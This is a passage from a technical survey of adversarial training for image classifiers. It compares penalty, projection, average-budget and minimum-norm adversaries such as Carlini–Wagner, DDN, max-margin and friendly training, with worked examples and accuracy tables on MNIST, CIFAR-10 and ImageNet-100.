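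Sinha and colleagues concede that the third term may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots. They also give a version without this term for a fixed set of test examples. It covers every attack that keeps the cost of each perturbation at most ρ, because the average cost then can't exceed ρ. The penalised adversary can therefore certify a network against perturbations in an ordinary ℓ2 ball, at least on those examples.

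The certificate's limit on the average loss also limits the error rate. When a network misclassifies an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss on that input is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the certified average loss is 0.07, the network misclassifies at most about 10% of the examples under any attack within the budget.

These results require the true maximum of the penalised objective. A search that stops early underestimates φ, which makes the bound too optimistic. Strong concavity rules this out, but in the main MNIST experiment it held for only 98% of the training examples. For the other 2%, the computed bound is an estimate.

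### Small and large budgets on MNIST

On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues trained a convolutional network with ELU units, setting γ to 0.04 times the average ℓ2 norm of the images, or about 0.37. To match the budgets, they set the ℓ2 radius for PGD and two fast-gradient adversaries to the root-mean-square length of the penalised perturbations. The iterative adversaries took 15 steps in both training and testing. Every network, including one trained without an adversary, classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly.

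Under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ PGD attacks, all the adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and the penalty-trained network made the fewest. Its mistakes also looked more reasonable to people, since the perturbed digit often resembled the one the network predicted.

Sinha and colleagues attribute the advantage to smaller input gradients near the data. Every attack in these tests followed gradients, and small gradients can be a form of gradient masking, so the results call for some caution. The certificate is better evidence because it does not depend on an attack failing, but it is reliable only for small perturbations.

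The advantage faded at larger budgets. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ, the penalised objective was no longer strongly concave for more than 10% of training examples, and the methods became harder to tell apart. Without strong concavity, the penalised adversary is a heuristic search like PGD. Lowering γ further brought diminishing gains in robustness.

They then compared training with the same ℓ2 penalty to training against ℓ∞ adversaries. At small budgets, the methods performed about equally well. At large budgets, the penalty-trained network was more accurate than the others on clean images and under small attacks in both norms, but less accurate under large attacks, especially in ℓ∞.

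The ℓ∞ adversaries in this comparison had a much larger total budget than the penalised ones. Sinha and colleagues set the ℓ∞ radius to the largest change to any pixel, averaged over the penalised perturbations, but an ℓ2 adversary changes only a few pixels by nearly that much. Stronger training perturbations could explain both the lower clean accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained networks and their better results under large attacks.

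A penalty can also be useful where no natural radius exists. In a simulated task, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. During training, a penalised adversary altered the state that followed each action. A fixed radius would have been hard to match to γ because the size of the perturbations depended on the agent's changing behaviour. In the original task, agents trained with and without the adversary both lasted about 400 steps. With gravity five times as strong, the agent trained with the adversary lasted 398.5 steps on average, and the agent trained without it lasted 189.8. With a pole twice as heavy, the averages were 334.0 and 150.1. These results show that the adversary helped, but not that a penalty works better than a ball.

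### Why an ℓ∞ penalty is hard to optimise

Penalising the squared ℓ∞ norm could make the ℓ∞ comparison fairer, but plain gradient ascent handles this penalty badly because it depends only on the largest coordinate. For example, if δ = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the penalty is γ/2 times the squared ℓ∞ norm, the penalty's gradient is (0.5γ, 0, 0). At the next step, the penalty pulls back the first coordinate and leaves the other two free to grow. On an image with thousands of pixels, it restrains only one pixel or a few at a time.

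The convergence proof fails for a related reason. Changing the third coordinate from 0.1 to 0.2 does not change the penalty, so the penalty adds no downward curvature in that direction. If the loss curves upwards there, no value of γ can make the objective concave.

Sinha and colleagues replace gradient ascent with a proximal method, which treats the loss and the penalty separately. It first takes a gradient step of size s on the loss alone. It then looks for a nearby point with a smaller penalty, by minimising half the squared Euclidean distance to the new δ plus s times the penalty. The solution cuts every coordinate to a common limit β that satisfies

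$$\sum_{|\delta_i|>\beta}\big(|\delta_i|-\beta\big)=s\gamma\beta.$$

If the gradient step ends at (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and sγ = 1, then β = 0.3 and the result is (0.3, 0.3, 0.1). The two cuts, 0.2 and 0.1, add up to 0.3. This is the same as projecting onto an ℓ∞ ball, except that the penalty sets a new radius at every step.

In general, β is the sum of the absolute values of the k coordinates it cuts, divided by sγ + k. The paper prints the denominator as 1 + sγk, which solves the equation only if k = 1 or sγ = 1, so an implementation should use sγ + k.

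With this method, Sinha and colleagues could train all the networks in ℓ∞ at matching radii. The penalty again did well against small attacks and worse against large ones, so unequal budgets can't fully explain its weakness at large radii.

### Projection and penalty under one perceptual distance

Projection onto the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls takes one line of code, which is a good reason to prefer it for those norms. For more complicated distances, projection becomes an optimisation problem. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) compared projection with a penalty under LPIPS, a distance meant to reflect how different two images look to people. To compute LPIPS, one passes both images through a convolutional network, rescales the activations in each layer, and takes the ℓ2 distance between the results.

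Their first attack is a version of PGD. Each step should raise the loss as much as possible for a given change in LPIPS, and finding that step exactly would require inverting a very large matrix. The attack approximates the step with an iterative solver and then approximates the projection with a method based on Newton's. Their second attack uses a penalty:

$$\max_{x'}\; L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big).$$

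This penalty is zero inside the LPIPS ball and grows in proportion to the distance outside it. If the loss rises by g per unit of distance, any λ above g puts the maximum exactly at ε, and any λ below g puts no limit on the perturbation. So λ enforces a separate limit for each image, rather than trading loss against distance as γ does. The attack adjusts λ until the perturbation fits inside the ball, much as earlier attacks tuned a penalty to find minimal perturbations.

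The penalised attack was much stronger. The table shows percentage accuracies from a preliminary version of the CIFAR-10 experiments, in which both perceptual attacks had the same LPIPS bound. The ℓ2 attack has a radius of 1, and the spatial attack shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2 | Spatial | LPIPS, projected | LPIPS, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
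| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 87.0 | 52.4 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| ℓ2 PGD | 81.6 | 45.3 | 51.8 | 14.9 | 27.6 | 3.0 |
| Perceptual, own distance | 81.9 | 42.3 | 47.2 | 51.7 | 26.5 | 5.8 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 85.9 | 41.5 | 46.5 | 15.4 | 31.8 | 3.3 |

The network trained with ℓ2 PGD looks moderately robust under the projected attack, at 27.6%, but scores only 3.0% under the penalised one. Both attacks search the same set of images, so the projected attack must be missing many adversarial examples, probably because it relies on two approximations that PGD doesn't need in an ordinary norm ball. The result supports using a penalty when projection is difficult, but provides little evidence about norms where projection is exact.

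The last two rows come from perceptual adversarial training, which uses a faster version of the penalised attack as its adversary. It measures distance using either the network being trained or a fixed AlexNet network. Because this training tends to lower clean accuracy, Laidlaw and colleagues attack only the images that the network currently classifies correctly.

The final version of the paper reports tests on ImageNet-100 against five kinds of attack: ℓ2, ℓ∞, spatial, recolouring, and changes to the image's JPEG coefficients. Perceptual training used none of these attacks, but the resulting network classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. Perceptual training changes both the distance and the search, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain comes from the penalty. The broader distance seems the more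 likely source. Even so, the penalised attack reduced the most robust network on ImageNet-100 to 2.4% accuracy.

### Average budgets on CIFAR-10

A limit on the average perturbation size allows stronger attacks than a ball of the same size. Suppose one image needs an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.3 to change the network's answer and another needs 0.6. An adversary confined to a ball of radius 0.5 can fool the network only on the first image. An adversary whose mean squared perturbation can be up to 0.5², or 0.25, can fool it on both, since the mean of 0.3² and 0.6² is 0.225.

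Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, point out that papers motivated by average budgets had still tested their networks with ordinary per-image attacks. They designed an attack that spends an average budget directly. For ℓ2 perturbations with a root-mean-square size of r, a single step moves each input along its gradient by

$$r\times\frac{\text{length of this input's gradient}}{\text{root-mean-square gradient length over the data}}.$$

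For gradients of 1 and 3 and r = √1.25, this gives perturbations of 0.5 and 1.5, the same as the penalty at γ = 2, without having to choose γ. The full attack takes 50 smaller steps and projects the perturbations of all the images together whenever their combined size exceeds the budget.

They ran the attack on leading CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and averaged the accuracies, shown here in %.

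| Attack | Loss | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, budget per image | several | 57.66 | 75.78 |
| Average budget | Cross-entropy | 61.32 | 74.62 |
| Average budget | Logit ratio | 79.00 | 78.69 |
| Average budget | Logit ratio, zero once wrong | 45.46 | 61.69 |

The logit ratio is the difference between the logits of the correct class and its strongest rival, divided by the spread of the top three logits. The last loss in the table becomes zero once an image is misclassified, so the attack uses no more of its budget on that image. With this loss, the attack reduced accuracy to 12 points below AutoAttack's result in ℓ∞ and 14 points below it in ℓ2. With cross-entropy, the attack was weaker than AutoAttack in ℓ∞, even though any perturbations that satisfy the per-image limit also satisfy the average budget. The adversary of Sinha and colleagues also uses an average budget,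 and with cross-entropy it may waste part of that budget during training on images that are already misclassified.

Bai and colleagues propose two training methods based on their attack but do not test them. Their results show that networks which withstand a limited perturbation of every image can be much weaker against an attack whose budget is averaged over images. The results do not show whether training with an average budget would fix this, or how much it would reduce clean accuracy.

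### Putting the price on clean loss

A later approach keeps the ball and penalises clean loss instead of distance. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) introduces DALE, which minimises the loss on perturbed inputs while keeping the loss on clean inputs below a limit ρ (unrelated to the Wasserstein budget above). A multiplier sets the weight of the clean loss in each parameter update, rising when that loss exceeds ρ and falling when it is below ρ. Like TRADES, DALE balances robustness against clean accuracy through the network's objective and keeps the adversary's distance limit fixed. With DALE, however, one chooses an acceptable clean loss, and training determines the weight.

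DALE also changes the search by sampling perturbations from the ball, with higher-loss perturbations more likely, instead of looking for the single worst one. It samples them using Langevin steps, which add random noise to each gradient step before the projection.

With ρ = 0.5, DALE reached 86.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.4% under a 20-step PGD attack. On MNIST it reached 99.3% clean accuracy and 94.0% under a 10-step attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) compares accuracies (in %) on CIFAR-10 for different numbers of steps in the training adversary, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

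| Training adversary | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 step | 92.9 | 23.7 |
| DALE, 1 step | 87.2 | 39.0 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.8 | 48.1 |
| DALE, 10 steps | 82.2 | 51.2 |

DALE was more robust at both step counts and less accurate on clean images. Part of the difference may come from a different position on the same trade-off, since Robey also found that a larger ρ lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy. But with ρ = 0.5, DALE matched the robustness of ten-step PGD training and was 2.2 points more accurate on clean images, which a shift along one trade-off curve would not produce. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of sampling from that of the limit on clean loss, and 20-step PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack. The 15-point gain with a single step is the most useful result for anyone with limited computing time, if it holds up under stronger attacks.

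## Searching for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer

A minimum-norm adversary looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network's answer wrong. Unlike the adversaries described so far, it doesn't need a radius, penalty weight or average budget chosen in advance. Images farther from the decision boundary get larger perturbations. The length of an image's smallest perturbation is its margin, which is a distance in input space, whereas the margin for the linear classifiers above was a score.

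Projection can't solve this problem. PGD can project onto a norm ball because a simple formula gives the nearest point in the ball. Here the constraint is on the network's answer, and no formula describes the set of inputs that a deep network gets wrong. Projecting x onto that set would mean finding the misclassified input nearest to x, which is the original problem. The answer also has no gradient for the search to follow, because it is a class label that stays the same under almost every tiny change to the input.

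### Turning the constraint into a penalty

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* replaced the constraint with a loss. For a chosen wrong class t, it minimised

$$c\,\|\delta\|+L(\theta,x+\delta,t)$$

with L-BFGS, an optimiser that can keep pixels within their range, and repeated this for different values of c. A small c lets the perturbation grow, so the best value is the largest one at which the network still answers t. (The paper describes a search for the smallest, which must be a slip, since distance costs nothing as c approaches zero.) This gives the exact solution if the loss is convex, but only an approximation for a neural network. It was also slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that training on such examples was impractical at the time because every training step would have contained an expensive optimisation.

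In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner put the constant on the other term and changed the loss:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,h(x+\delta),\qquad h(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\;0\Big).$$

Here $Z_i$ is the logit for class i. The function h measures how far the logit of the target class t is below the largest other logit, and it is zero once t's logit is at least as large. After that only the distance matters, so the search moves back towards the clean image until it reaches the decision boundary. Cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps falling as t's logit rises further above the others. For an untargeted attack, h is instead the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, again cut off at zero.

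The pixel range needs some care. Clipping after each step interferes with optimisers that use momentum, and clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel stuck where its gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner therefore optimise a new variable w and set

$$x+\delta=\tfrac12\,(\tanh(w)+1).$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image.

They choose c by binary search, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. When they compared different losses, they tried 20 values of c for each attack, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each value. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one found with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. The version of the attack in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, keeps the closest successful example found with any c.

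### Why one constant does not suit every input

Suppose that the correct class leads by m logits and that the lead shrinks by g per unit of distance in some direction. The search then minimises

$$\delta^2+c\,\max(m-g\delta,\,0).$$

The boundary is at δ = m/g. Before the boundary, the slope of the objective is 2δ − cg, so the search stops at δ = cg/2 if that comes first. It reaches the boundary only if

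$$c\ge\frac{2m}{g^2}.$$

With a lead of 8 and a slope of 40, the boundary is at 0.2 and c must be at least 0.01. Adversarial training tends to make the network less sensitive and push the boundary farther away. For example, with a lead of 4 and a slope of 5, the boundary is at 0.8 and c must be at least 0.32, which is 32 times the previous minimum.

Real networks vary much more than this. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best constant for the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. The best constant was often higher for adversarially trained networks.

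In the linear example, any constant c above the threshold gives the same perturbation. In a deep network, if c is too large, the first steps move quickly towards a wrong answer with almost no penalty for distance, so the search may reach the boundary at a point further away than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations.

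The required constant can even change during a single search. For one loss based on the network's output probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large at the end. Logits change much more evenly during the search, so a loss built on them can work with one constant per image.

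Finding that constant takes many gradient computations. In Rony and colleagues' tests, the attack used about 36,000 per CIFAR-10 image, while Mądry and colleagues' training adversary uses seven.

### Decoupling direction and norm

Rony and colleagues removed the constant with Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which uses the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction and adjusts its length by a separate rule. DDN starts from the clean image with an allowed norm ε, and each iteration does the following.

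1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current input, rescale it to length α and add it to δ.
2. If the network's answer at the current input was already wrong, shrink ε by a fixed percentage. If it was right, enlarge ε by the same percentage.
3. Rescale δ to length exactly ε. Unlike the projection in PGD, this can lengthen δ as well as shorten it.
4. Clip the pixels to their valid range.

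DDN returns the smallest perturbation it tried that produced a wrong answer. Rony and colleagues start with a norm of ε = 1 and change it by 5% at each step. After a hundred reductions, the norm is about 0.006, roughly the smallest change that survives rounding to 256 brightness levels.

We can apply the method to the curved loss from the PGD example, 3δ₁ − 3δ₁² − 4δ₂. Suppose the network's answer becomes wrong when this loss reaches 3. To make the changes easy to see, we start with ε = 0.5, change it by 20% and keep α at 0.5.

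| Iteration | Answer before | Allowed norm | δ after rescaling | Loss | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.600 | (0.36, −0.48) | 2.61 | Right |
| 2 | Right | 0.720 | (0.31, −0.65) | 3.24 | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.576 | (0.21, −0.54) | 2.64 | Right |
| 4 | Right | 0.691 | (0.26, −0.64) | 3.14 | Wrong |

In the first iteration, the gradient at the clean input is (3, −4), so the step is (0.3, −0.4). The clean answer was right, so ε grows to 0.6 and the step is stretched to that length. From the second iteration on, δ crosses the boundary each time and its direction improves. A 20% reduction and a 20% increase together multiply ε by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so each successful perturbation is 4% shorter than the last. Two more iterations give a successful perturbation of norm 0.664, compared with a true minimum of 0.659.

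On real images, 100 iterations were enough to compete with the much slower Carlini–Wagner attack. The average ℓ2 norm of the perturbations was 0.150 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.154 for Carlini–Wagner, and the two attacks' averages were within 5% of each other on MNIST. That made training on minimum-norm perturbations feasible, although 100 gradients per update is still far more than PGD training needs.

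### Training on the nearest wrong answer

At each update, Rony and colleagues run DDN on the current network and train the network on the perturbed images with their original labels. This should push the decision boundary away from each original image. DDN then needs larger perturbations to cross the boundary, so the perturbations grow as the network becomes more robust.

However, the method caps the perturbation's norm at 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. If changing the answer requires a larger perturbation, the method shortens it to the cap, and the network trains on an input that it may still classify correctly. This is probably common late in training, since the finished CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks of norm 1 on 39.9% of test images. For such images, the method amounts to training in a fixed ball.

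Rony and colleagues compared their networks with those of Mądry and colleagues, using the smallest perturbation that any of three attacks found for each image. The table gives accuracies in %, with the attacks limited in ℓ2 norm.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (norms 1.5 and 2) | Mądry and colleagues | 98.53 | 67.3 | 38.6 |
| | DDN | 99.01 | 87.2 | 74.8 |
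| CIFAR-10 (norms 0.5 and 1) | Mądry and colleagues | 87.3 | 56.1 | 24.4 |
| | DDN | 89.0 | 67.6 | 39.9 |

The comparison favours DDN because Mądry and colleagues trained their networks against ℓ∞ perturbations. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) make a fairer comparison in *MMA Training*. They tested the published DDN networks and their own networks, trained with ℓ2 PGD, against 100-step PGD attacks and perturbations transferred from other networks.

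Most of the DDN networks' advantage disappeared. On MNIST at norm 2, the DDN network had 77.7% accuracy and a network trained with PGD at that radius had 72.7%. The lead had shrunk from 36 points to 5. On CIFAR-10 at norm 0.5, the DDN network had 66.5%, while PGD training reached 65.6% with a radius of 0.5 and 66.7% with a radius of 1. The DDN networks were also larger, which may have raised their accuracy.

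### A separate radius for every example

Max-margin adversarial training, which Ding and colleagues introduced in the same paper, treats the distance to the boundary as the quantity to increase. Its objective is to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{right}}\max\big(0,\;d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\big)+\beta\sum_{\text{wrong}}L(\theta,x_j,y_j),$$

where $d_\theta$ is the margin. Images that the network already gets wrong receive ordinary training. Images that it gets right have their margins increased until they reach $d_{\max}$, after which they drop out of the first sum.

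Ding and colleagues prove that, if the loss is smooth and the nearest boundary point is unique, the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters is proportional to the gradient of the loss at that point. Training can therefore increase the margin by finding the smallest successful perturbation, holding it fixed and lowering the loss there, even though the nearest boundary point moves when the parameters change. The model then classifies the old boundary point correctly, and the boundary moves outwards.

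Training with a fixed radius larger than an image's margin is not guaranteed to increase that margin. Suppose the margin is 0.3 and the radius is 1. An update can lower the loss at distance 1 while raising it at distance 0.2, which moves the boundary closer. If the radius is smaller than the margin, lowering the highest loss within that radius increases a lower bound on the margin.

The algorithm stores a radius for each training image. When the image comes up again, PGD searches a ball of that radius, and then a bisection lengthens or shortens the perturbation along the same direction until it reaches the boundary. The algorithm stores the new length as the image's radius. To make training stable, Ding and colleagues replace the strongest rival logit with a smooth combination of all the rivals. This moves the stopping point slightly inside the true boundary, so the network usually still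 classifies the training example correctly, but narrowly.

Of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 37.8% had margins below 0.05 after PGD training with an ℓ2 radius of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training with $d_{\max}$ = 3. PGD training had mostly increased margins that were already large.

Their ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 show a similar difference. The second column gives the radius for PGD and $d_{\max}$ for max-margin training. Accuracies are in %.

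| Training | Limit | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 12.33 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 22.73 |
| PGD | 24/255 | 10.90 | 10.60 | 10.34 | 10.00 |
| Max-margin | 12/255 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 11.45 |
| Max-margin | 32/255 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 18.91 |

PGD training failed at a radius of 24/255, but max-margin training still produced a useful network at 32/255. Most images never reach such a large margin, and the algorithm doesn't force them to. PGD training also worked when Ding and colleagues raised the radius gradually from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs (passes through the training data), giving 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255. TRADES, with 84.9% clean accuracy, had 52.9% robust accuracy at 8/255, well above that of every network in the table.

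The max-margin figures in ℓ∞ are probably too high. Adding transferred perturbations, which were made for other networks, to the direct attacks lowered the accuracy of the last network in the table from 50.2% to 47.2% at 8/255, so the direct attacks had missed some perturbations that change the answer. The PGD-trained networks were barely affected. An earlier version of the max-margin method, which trained less on clean images, lost 7.4 points in the same test. Ding and colleagues also tried a gradient-free attack and found no further failures, but they used only 100 images.

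### Stopping PGD soon after the answer changes

Friendly adversarial training is a smaller change to the usual procedure. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, keep PGD and its norm ball, but stop each search τ steps after the network first gives a wrong answer, or immediately if τ = 0. If the network is never wrong during the search, PGD uses all its steps, so images that are hard to attack still get the strongest perturbation the search can find.

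They argue that full PGD often moves an image far into another class's region, where it lies among correctly labelled images of that class. Fitting both is difficult, especially early in training. Stopping early avoids most of this mixing. It also saves computation, because a weak network misclassifies the image after a few steps. As the network improves, the searches run longer and the examples become harder without a set schedule.

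The results below are for CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. The radii in the first column are those used in training, and accuracies are percentages. The attack in the last column uses PGD to optimise a Carlini–Wagner loss inside the ℓ∞ ball.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| Friendly, 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
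| Friendly, 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 54.47 |
| Friendly TRADES, 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 | 54.29 |
| Friendly TRADES, 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 | 54.36 |

At a radius of 8/255, stopping early added about two points of clean accuracy with little or no loss of robustness. Zhang and colleagues took the figures for standard training and TRADES from earlier papers, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. At 16/255, friendly training raised robust accuracy by four points under PGD but by less than two under the Carlini–Wagner loss, which suggests that part of the gain is specific to the attack used in training. With TRADES, the larger radius brought no gain under the Carlini–Wagner loss. All these tests used gradient-based searches, and robust accuracy could be lower under an ensemble such as AutoAttack.

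The early stop makes larger training radii usable. On a smaller network, standard PGD training broke down at radii above about 0.06, while friendly training kept its clean accuracy much better. But networks trained by either method did poorly against the Carlini–Wagner loss once the training radius exceeded about 0.075.

### Are examples at the boundary too weak?

An obvious objection to all three methods is that they train the network on milder failures than PGD would find. At a boundary between two classes, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.7, and full PGD might raise it to several times that. If robustness comes from training on the worst case, an adversary that stops at the boundary should produce a less robust network.

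Ding and colleagues' ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10 allow a direct test. These accuracies, in %, include direct and transferred attacks. Including transferred attacks changed accuracy very little for the DDN network and the max-margin network with a limit of 1.

| Training | Limit | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.5 | 89.10 | 65.61 | 33.21 | 11.25 |
| PGD | 1.0 | 83.25 | 66.69 | 46.08 | 26.05 |
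| PGD | 2.0 | 71.05 | 59.76 | 47.85 | 35.29 |
| DDN | 1.0 | 89.05 | 66.51 | 39.02 | 16.60 |
| Max-margin | 1.0 | 88.02 | 66.18 | 37.75 | 15.58 |
| Max-margin | 2.0 | 84.22 | 65.91 | 45.66 | 27.40 |
| Max-margin | 3.0 | 82.11 | 64.22 | 46.41 | 30.23 |

The objection is right when the limits are equal. With a limit of 1, the DDN and max-margin networks, which were trained on weaker examples, were 7 to 8 points less robust than the PGD network against attacks of norm 1, but 5 to 6 points more accurate on clean images.

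But the limits need not be equal. Raising the max-margin limit to 2 gave nearly the same results as PGD with a radius of 1, both on clean images and under attack. Searching for the smallest perturbation may even offer a slightly better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. With a limit of 1, the max-margin network was about two points more robust at norm 1 than linear interpolation between the first two PGD networks gives at the same clean accuracy. The DDN network did better still, but its greater width makes that harder to interpret.

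Friendly training measures the effect of stopping early more directly, because τ can vary while everything else stays the same. Zhang and colleagues found that τ = 0 gave the highest clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than τ = 1. Beyond τ = 2, robust accuracy levelled off and clean accuracy kept falling. Examples exactly at the boundary seem too weak, but going one or two steps past it was enough in these experiments.

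PGD keeps a clear advantage against large perturbations. At norm 1.5, the PGD network with a radius of 2 was 5 points more robust than the best max-margin network in the table, but its clean accuracy was 11 points lower. Max-margin training does little to make an image robust at distances beyond its margin, which protects clean accuracy but leaves the network weaker against attacks that large.

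## Leaving out the projection

Even without a projection, an adversary that takes T steps of length α can't move an input further than Tα from its starting point. The CIFAR-10 adversary of Mądry and colleagues takes 7 steps of 2/255, so without its projection it could move a colour value by up to 14/255, compared with the ball's radius of 8/255. Their MNIST adversary takes 40 steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by up to 0.4, compared with a radius of 0.3. Both adversaries start from a random point in the ball, so they could end up as far as 22/255 and 0.7 from the clean image.

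An unprojected adversary that starts from the clean image and takes T steps of size α can't leave the ball of radius Tα, so it takes the same steps as PGD in that ball. Leaving out the projection therefore amounts to choosing a larger radius, which grows with the number of steps. With projection, the radius is fixed, and extra steps can only help the adversary search within it more thoroughly.

The limit of Tα applies only when every step has fixed length α. If each step is α times the raw gradient, the perturbation can move up to α times the sum of the gradients' lengths, so the limit grows as the loss gets steeper.

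### What a longer reach does

On the curved loss from the PGD example, 3δ₁ − 3δ₁² − 4δ₂, taking steps of 0.75 without projection makes only the second coordinate of the perturbation keep growing in size. It falls by 0.75 at every step, while the first coordinate alternates between 0.75 and 0 because the loss peaks between those values. After four steps the perturbation is (0, −3) and the loss is 12, whereas the highest loss in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 is 4.75. Each further pair of steps adds 6 to the loss. Cross-entropy has no upper limit either, so on an image only the pixel range eventually stops the growth.

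The perturbation can also change the true class. On MNIST, an unprojected adversary could turn every digit into the same grey square after 50 steps of 0.01 from the clean image. On CIFAR-10, it would need 14 steps of 2/255 to make the two closest training images of different classes identical, based on the distances Yang and colleagues measured. A strong enough adversary can also make the network give every image the same answer, as happened with the small MNIST networks.

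A direct test would train the same network against the same multi-step search with and without projection, but published examples are hard to find. Results for larger balls give a rough idea of how much clean accuracy would fall without projection. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks with ten PGD steps of 2/255 at several ℓ∞ radii. Clean accuracy was 80.7% at a radius of 8/255 and 66.7% at 14/255. An unprojected adversary that takes seven steps of 2/255 from the clean image also stays within 14/255 but searches that ball with fewer steps, so removing the projection at 8/255 would probably lower clean accuracy by somewhat less than 14 points.

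Training with larger perturbations can improve robustness at the original radius, up to a point. De Jorge and colleagues also tested this with GradAlign, a one-step method that penalises differences between the gradients at nearby points. They kept the test radius at 8/255 and varied the training radius. Increasing the training radius from 8/255 to 12/255 raised robust accuracy from 48.1% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 81.9% to 73.3%. At 16/255, robust accuracy was 46.7% and clean accuracy was 61.3%, both lower than at 8/255.

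### Catastrophic overfitting

The best-controlled evidence on leaving out the projection comes from one-step training, where researchers usually call the projection clipping. Any comparison is complicated by a characteristic failure of one-step training, in which the network becomes robust only to the attack used in training, as Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network did. De Jorge and colleagues credit Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) with showing that robustness to multi-step attacks can vanish suddenly during training, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

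Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while the network still withstood FGSM. When Pan repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Someone who monitored only clean and FGSM accuracy would think that training was going well. The collapse differs in speed from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually (*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, 2025).

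A fixed step length makes the failure possible. Training only has to lower the loss where the step lands, so the loss can stay high along the way. Suppose the loss along the step direction is 12t(1 − t), where t = 1 is the full step. FGSM lands at t = 1, where the loss is 0. A search with steps a quarter as long climbs to t = 0.5, where the loss is 3. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found a similar pattern in a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM stayed high for a perturbation of 6/255 but dropped sharply for one of 2/255.

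The training adversary then stops being useful. In Pan's run, the cosine between the FGSM and ten-step PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0 during the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few training perturbations lower the loss even before the collapse. After the collapse, the network trains on examples that are barely adversarial, which would explain why clean accuracy improves.

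Wong, Rice and Kolter's remedy, RS-FGSM, starts from a random point in the ball, takes a single step and clips the result. Training still collapses, but at a larger radius. In de Jorge and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, plain FGSM training worked at radii up to 6/255 and collapsed at 8/255, while RS-FGSM worked at 8/255 and collapsed at 10/255. GradAlign, introduced by Andriushchenko and Flammarion in 2020, avoided the collapse at every radius up to 16/255 but tripled the compute needed for training.

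### Strong noise without clipping

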